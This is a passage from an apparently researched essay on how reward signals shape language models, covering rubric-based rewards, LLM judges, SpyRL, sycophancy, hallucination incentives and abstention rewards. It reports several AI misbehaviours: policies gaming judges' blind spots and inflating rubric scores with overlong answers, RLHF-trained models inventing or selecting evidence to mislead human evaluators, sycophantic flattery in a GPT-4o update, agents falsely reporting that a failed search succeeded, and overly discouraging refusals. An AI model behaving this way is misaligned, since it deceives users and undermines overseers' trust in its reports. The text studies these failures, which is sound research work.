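Even so, rubrics worked better than asking a judge for an overall score. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
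| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating after reading a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

In these rubric runs, the judge read all the criteria and gave one rating, which had worked better than the weighted sum. Model-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians' rubrics when they were based on a reference answer. Those written without one did no better than a judge given the reference answer but no rubric, so much of the signal's reliability came from the reference answers.

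GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards in training and also graded the main HealthBench evaluations, so some of the gain may be specific to that judge. On a multiple-choice science test, which is a more independent check, the best rubric method improved on overall ratings by up to 7% in relative terms. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which combining rubrics for open-ended questions with answer checks for closed ones worked better than using either alone.

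### Do the gains survive a different judge?

Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with two judges of different quality. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the policy had newly met according to its training judge and measured the share that all three of their stronger judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The training judges often gave credit when a response met only half of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or only mentioned the right topic.

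A better judge can't fix a bad rubric, though. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a 7-point scale, ratings for completeness rose by 1.07, while ratings for factual correctness fell by 0.85 and ratings for conciseness fell by 2.91. It is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong, and about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including certain content. Less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted material.

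*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum. Training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria for that case.

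The researchers could see the incentive before training. When they edited the original model's answers, naming one more specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Their remedy is to group related criteria and give credit only if a response meets every criterion in a group. Each group also has a failure clause that removes the credit if the response has a serious fault, such as delaying urgent care. Training with these grouped criteria raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still well below the model's score before training.

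In the fever example, grouping the first two criteria would cut Answer B's reward to 0.15, but it would also cut Answer A's to zero because Answer A doesn't list warning signs. Deciding which criteria belong together therefore takes as much medical judgement as writing them.

Physicians wrote the criteria in this test, but a model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, marked the answers. The researchers also asked two models to compare answers without any rubric. They preferred the untrained model in these shares of comparisons:

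| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

By both judges' scores, rubric training made medical answers worse and writing much better. In science, the two judges' scores led to opposite conclusions about the same policies, so a researcher who used only one judge could have reported either a large gain or a large loss.

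Developers can watch for this kind of decline during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from another model family score the policy's answers every 20 steps, alongside the training judge. If either judge is too generous by a constant amount, the gap between their scores doesn't change, so a widening gap suggests the policy is learning to satisfy the training judge in particular. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026), which used 600 training steps, reports that the problem typically appears in the last third of training, so a short trial run could miss it.

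### Hiding a checkable fact in an open-ended task

Another approach is to redesign the task so that part of it has a known answer. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns open-ended training data into multiple-choice questions, so a program can check the model's choice. The reward still depends on how someone decided which option was right.

*From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game called SpyRL, which creates a fact that a program can check. In the summarization version, five players, all run by the model in training, summarize the same report. One of them, the spy, gets a copy with 20% of the text masked. Each player then reads all five summaries and votes on which one the spy wrote. The program has a record of which player is the spy, so it can reward correct votes without a human label or an outside judge.

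The summaries earn rewards according to the votes. If the game's two adjustable weights are both 1, the rewards are

spy: −(s − a)

other players: (s − a)/4 − (v − a)

where s is the number of votes for the spy, v the number for the player in question, and a the average among the four players who aren't the spy. Suppose the spy gets three votes and one other player gets two. Then a is 0.5, and the spy's reward is −2.5. The other suspected player gets −0.875, and the remaining three get +1.125 each. A player with the full report can therefore still lose by writing a summary that looks poorly informed.

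Only the votes can be checked against a fact. The reward for a summary still depends on models' opinions, although the models learned to vote through that check. The check also covers missing information rather than quality in general, so a dull but complete summary might attract no votes.

In creative writing, ten PhD students ranked anonymous responses to 400 prompts and preferred those from the SpyRL-trained Qwen3-4B to the original model's 80% of the time on one set and 85% on the other. GPT-4o rated SpyRL's writing nearly even with that of a model trained on rubrics, preferring SpyRL's about 48% to 49% of the time. The rubric training had also used GPT-4o as its judge, which cost about $900 and may have favoured the rubric-trained model in this comparison.

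The skill didn't always carry over to other tasks. A model trained on the mathematics version of the game wrote worse stories than the untrained model, winning 40.9% of comparisons against it. Developers would probably have to design a suitable game for each kind of work.

### Can model graders extend human judgement?

Supporters of model graders assume that judging is easier than doing, as Leike and colleagues argued about human evaluators. If so, a model could apply people's standards to far more responses than people could read, and perhaps to work that people would struggle to assess alone. Bai and colleagues say this works only if the supervisor's abilities keep pace with those of the model it supervises and the supervisor remains aligned with what people want.

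The main worry is that the grader may miss the same errors that the policy makes. Yang and colleagues warn that correlated errors become more of a problem as feedback relies less on independent evidence. Suppose a policy makes two kinds of mistake, each in 10% of its answers, and the grader detects only one kind. Training could eliminate that kind and leave the other unchanged. The grader would then give a perfect score to a policy that is still wrong in 10% of its answers.

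Adding judges helps only if they miss different errors. If three judges each miss 20% of errors independently, all three will miss the same error 0.8% of the time, compared with 20% if they have identical blind spots. Agreement between judges can't distinguish these cases, because judges with the same blind spots also agree.

*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) trained models on a learned judge's checklist scores, then tested them on instructions that a program could check. Scores on these tests rose by up to 11.1 points, so rewards from a fallible judge can produce real improvement. But when the policy judged its own outputs, it became too lenient, and training needed safeguards to stop the rewards from inflating.

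*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found signs that a policy had adapted to its judge's weaknesses. A judge from the same family as the training judge passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria before training and nearly half afterward. The related judge's scores also showed a smaller decline in quality, so a developer relying on them would have underestimated the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak and strong training judges made different numbers of mistakes but in almost the same proportions of each type. This suggests that many models share some weaknesses, and the researchers don't rule out that their three stronger judges have them too.

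A more decisive experiment would use tasks where the researchers know the truth but the policy and grader don't. The researchers could measure which errors the grader misses, then train the policy and see whether those errors persist or become more common while others become rarer. They could also check whether judges from different model families miss the same errors more often than chance would predict. Repeating the experiment with policies increasingly stronger than their grader would test how far graders can rely on judging being easier than doing.

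To test whether a grader extends human judgement to tasks with no known answer, qualified people would need to compare responses from before and after training without knowing which were which. If it does, their ratings should rise along with the grader's score. SpyRL passed a test of this kind for short pieces of creative writing, which most readers can judge. For medical advice, where mistakes are harder to spot and matter more, both Mahmoud and colleagues and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used other models to make the comparison.

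## Have assistants become more truthful?

Most users can't check much of what an assistant tells them, so they need its claims to be true, its confidence to match its accuracy, and it to agree with them only when they are right. Developers have published measurements of all three since the first chatbots, and scores have often improved. But a new model usually differs from the old one in size, pretraining data and tools, not only in training signals. The best evidence about a signal therefore comes from testing one model before and after a training stage, or from changing only the reward.

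### InstructGPT and invented facts

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness, meaning whether a model's statements about the world are true. They did not measure honesty, because that requires comparing the statements with the model's beliefs, which they had no way to find out.

The first test of InstructGPT's truthfulness used tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The second test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. According to the introduction of the InstructGPT paper, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, though the results section describes the improvement as small but significant. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the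 same size.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of human preferences, because GPT-3 had not learned from demonstrations either. In the paper's chart of invented facts, models trained only with SFT invented facts less often than models also trained with RL. The demonstrations therefore seem to explain the improvement, and RL seems to have undone part of it. One possible reason is that OpenAI told labelers to prioritize helpfulness when they produced training data, and to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations.

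### Why pretrained models are calibrated and still make things up

GPT-4 allows a cleaner comparison because OpenAI tested the same model before and after RL. On multiple-choice questions, its expected calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.074. This test used the probabilities the model assigned to options A to D, not confidence expressed in words.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining produces good calibration. If a model gives 90% probability to answers that are right 70% of the time, its average loss is −0.7 log 0.9 − 0.3 log 0.1, or about 0.76. Giving them 70% would lower the loss to 0.61, so training pushes the probability down. A reward for right answers pushes it up, because always picking the 70% option earns 0.7 on average, while picking it 70% of the time and the other option otherwise earns 0.58.

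Good calibration doesn't prevent hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove this by comparing writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Half of the statements come from the training distribution, which they assume contains no errors, and half are random falsehoods. Any language model can do the sorting if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Their result is

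error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

where m is the share of statements the model sorts wrongly, V and E are the numbers of valid and false responses, and δ is the model's miscalibration at the threshold. For an obscure person's birthday, there are 364 false dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the model sorts 40% of such statements wrongly and is well calibrated, it must give a false date at least 79% of the time.

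A pretrained model's error rate on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The argument builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If many cases appear only once in the sample, many others probably don't appear at all.

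Kalai and colleagues don't conclude that hallucinations are inevitable. A program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for sums and otherwise answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be a badly calibrated model of ordinary text. To stop hallucinations, post-training therefore has to change the probabilities learned in pretraining, and some loss of calibration in this technical sense may be worth accepting.

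### Raters who prefer agreement

Human comparisons can also teach a model to agree with its user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found all of them sycophantic. When a user questioned its correct answers and asked if it was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

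The researchers then looked for a cause in the training signal. In about 15,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's published data, matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. The researchers also tested the preference model used for Claude 2 on users' misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic response higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response scored higher 45% of the time.

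A best-of-N experiment showed that this preference affects what users see. Researchers used the same preference model to select responses with and without a request for truthful answers added to the conversation it scored. Without the request, the model selected more sycophantic responses. The candidates came from the same policy, so the difference must come from the scoring. However, Claude 2 was already sycophantic before RL began, and only some kinds of sycophancy increased during RL, so pretraining and SFT probably contributed too.

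Human feedback can also make wrong answers harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, or each program written for a coding problem. RLHF made the answers more convincing without making them more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programs. Some trained models supported wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, or wrote programs that were harder to read but passed simple tests.

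Because the researchers compared models before and after RLHF, the result is strong evidence that the training signal was the cause. The result also depends on the time limit, since people with an hour for each answer would catch more errors.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about a day.

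OpenAI first attributed GPT‑4o's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

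Changing only the weights of the training signals can make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one. Suppose the primary signal gives the honest answer 1 point more than the flattering one, while user ratings give the flattering answer 0.5 points more. With 80% of the weight on the primary signal and the rest on user ratings, the honest answer leads by 0.7 points. With 30% on the primary signal, the flattering answer leads by 0.05.

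OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment and gives no results from removing one change at a time. The update also included better use of memory (information kept from a user's earlier conversations) and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. User ratings are therefore a plausible cause, identified by the people with the best access to the data, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much they contributed.

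The failure to catch the problem is better documented. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. But the trial measured success with thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so, like the new reward, it was likely to miss a fault that users enjoyed. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and launched the update anyway. It later called that decision wrong. It has since promised to treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, whereas it had previously used tests for them mostly to track progress.

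To train GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward. On OpenAI's own sycophancy test, where lower is better, the score fell from 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main non-reasoning model. In early measurements of real conversations, sycophancy fell by 69% with free users and 75% with paying users. The reward targeted sycophancy directly, so it probably helped, but GPT-5 was also a new model, and its other changes may have contributed.

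### Reasoning models that rarely decline

In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 hallucinated on 33% of the questions in PersonQA, a set of questions about people, compared with 16% for the earlier o1. But o3 also got more answers right, 59% compared with 47%. OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall.

If both percentages cover all the questions, o1 gave neither a right answer nor an invented one 37% of the time, and o3 only 8%. Which model is better depends on how heavily wrong answers count. If each one cancels a right answer, o1 scores 31 and o3 scores 26. OpenAI didn't establish why o3 behaved differently, and the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that more RL was responsible.

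*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) tested answer-only training more directly, by giving models mathematics problems that lacked the information needed to solve them. Ordinary RL on solvable problems made models more than 80% less likely to decline these questions, apparently because they had learned from training that every problem has an answer. When 10% of the training problems were unanswerable and declining was the correct response to them, models regained much of their caution with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

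Ma and colleagues' experiment on competition problems shows that the same kind of training can also make a model overconfident about questions that do have answers.

### When a guess pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep hallucinating after post-training because most tests reward guessing. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing someone's birthday. If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, the guess is worth 0.1 points on average and admitting ignorance is worth nothing. More generally, if a wrong answer costs c points and the model is right with probability p,

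expected score = p − (1 − p)c

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 − 0.9, or −0.8, on average. Answering then scores higher on average than "I don't know", which earns 0, only if the chance of being right is above 50%.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the rule in each question, telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. With this penalty in the formula, answering is worthwhile exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, 75% gives 3 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 90% gives 9. Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have also taken off marks for wrong answers.

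Stating the threshold matters because people disagree about how heavily to penalize errors. If the penalty is secret, a cautious model will do better under some penalties and a bold one under others. If the threshold is stated, a single model can adjust to all of them.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a rubric under which admitting ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations. The researchers therefore doubt that adding more hallucination tests will help much while the best-known tests still penalize uncertainty.

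When it announced the paper, OpenAI compared two of its own small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column applies a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

On a leaderboard that counts only right answers, o4-mini would rank first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong ones.

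Kalai and colleagues' argument has a gap, because benchmarks are not usually the training reward. They influence training through developers' choices, and the paper reports no experiment in which new scoring rules led to a more truthful model. But its arithmetic applies directly to RL on checkable answers. A program that compares an answer with the correct one gives 0 to both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so guessing never lowers the model's reward during training.

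### Paying for abstention and honest confidence

The simplest remedy is to change the reward. In *TruthRL* (2025), Wei, Yang and colleagues give the model 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. They report 28.9% less hallucination than with ordinary RL across four sets of factual questions.

Suppose a model being trained with GRPO answers a question correctly in 2 of 16 responses, declines to answer in 4 and answers wrongly in 10. With an ordinary 1-or-0 reward, right answers get an advantage of +2.65, while declining and wrong answers both get −0.38. With the three-level reward, right answers get +2.12, declining gets +0.71 and wrong answers get −0.71.

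This reward can also make a policy give up too early. In the example, only 2 of the policy's 12 attempts are right, so declining gets a higher average reward than answering. Declining is sensible when the question asks for an obscure birthday. But if the question is a mathematics problem that the policy could learn to solve, the policy will attempt it less often and have fewer successes to learn from. A fixed penalty therefore works better for questions that require knowledge the policy lacks than for skills it is still developing.

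A model can instead answer every question and state its confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* does this by subtracting the Brier score from the reward for correctness. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

The expected score is highest, at p², when the model's stated confidence q equals p, the chance that its answer is right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns an average of 0.36 if the model states 60% and 0.20 if it states 100%. Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

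The logarithmic score used in pretraining also rewards accurate confidence, but adding it to the correctness reward can favor bad answers. A model that has a 50% chance of being right and states 50% confidence would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. It could earn 0 by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. The Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty never exceeds 1.

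These experiments are among the clearest evidence that training signals affect truthfulness, because the researchers changed the reward and compared the resulting models. The evidence about any loss of accuracy is less clear, because *Beyond Binary Rewards* and Ma and colleagues reached different results.

### Measurements from 2026

Some recent models decline to answer far more readily than o3 did. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of test results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model gave wrong answers to 12.1% of the questions in ECLeKTic, a multilingual test of facts, and chose "Unsure" on 55.2%. Its share of wrong answers was the lowest of the models compared, and the summary describes the model as well calibrated.

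The figures don't establish whether the model is calibrated. If the remaining 32.7% of answers were right, the model was wrong on 27% of the questions it attempted. Either a calibrated or an overconfident model could get that result, and only its stated confidence would tell them apart. The figures do show caution, which would earn no points on the nine benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know".

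The same summary includes results from a test in which each question contains a false assumption. Mythos Preview rejected the assumption 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had made this test harder, so these scores can't be compared with those it published for earlier models.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had markedly improved on Sonnet 4.6 in both hallucination and sycophancy, but it had a reservation about "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging. A reward that only penalizes agreement would favor such responses even when the user is right, so a good test of sycophancy has to include cases where the model should agree.

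For OpenAI's latest generation of models, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures hallucination on cases that users flagged. These cases reflect errors that people noticed and cared about, but they can favor a new model over the one whose mistakes were flagged. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, and their mistakes are independent. On a set of only the first model's mistakes, the first would be wrong every time and the second about 10% of the time. Flagged cases also leave out the convincing errors that Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied, because users don't notice them.

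OpenAI also tests whether its models deceive users about coding work, and how they behave when their search tool is broken. These tests have become more important as assistants do more work that users don't see. An agent can get every fact about the world right and still mislead its user by claiming that a failed search succeeded.

Independent tests, such as Dekoninck and colleagues' test with false theorems, have also found large differences between models, but outsiders can't trace these differences to a training signal. OpenAI attributes Astra's better overall alignment to changes ranging from the composition of its pretraining data to grading during RL, and doesn't separate their effects.

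Truthfulness is hardest to measure when a claim is a matter of judgement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's assessment of how its November model, Claude Mythos 5.2, helped experts with demanding scientific tasks. Anthropic found the model highly capable at reviewing literature and analyzing data, but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". It overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work and cited papers that were only superficially relevant. An answer key can't correct this kind of overconfidence, because deciding whether an idea is new takes someone who knows the field.
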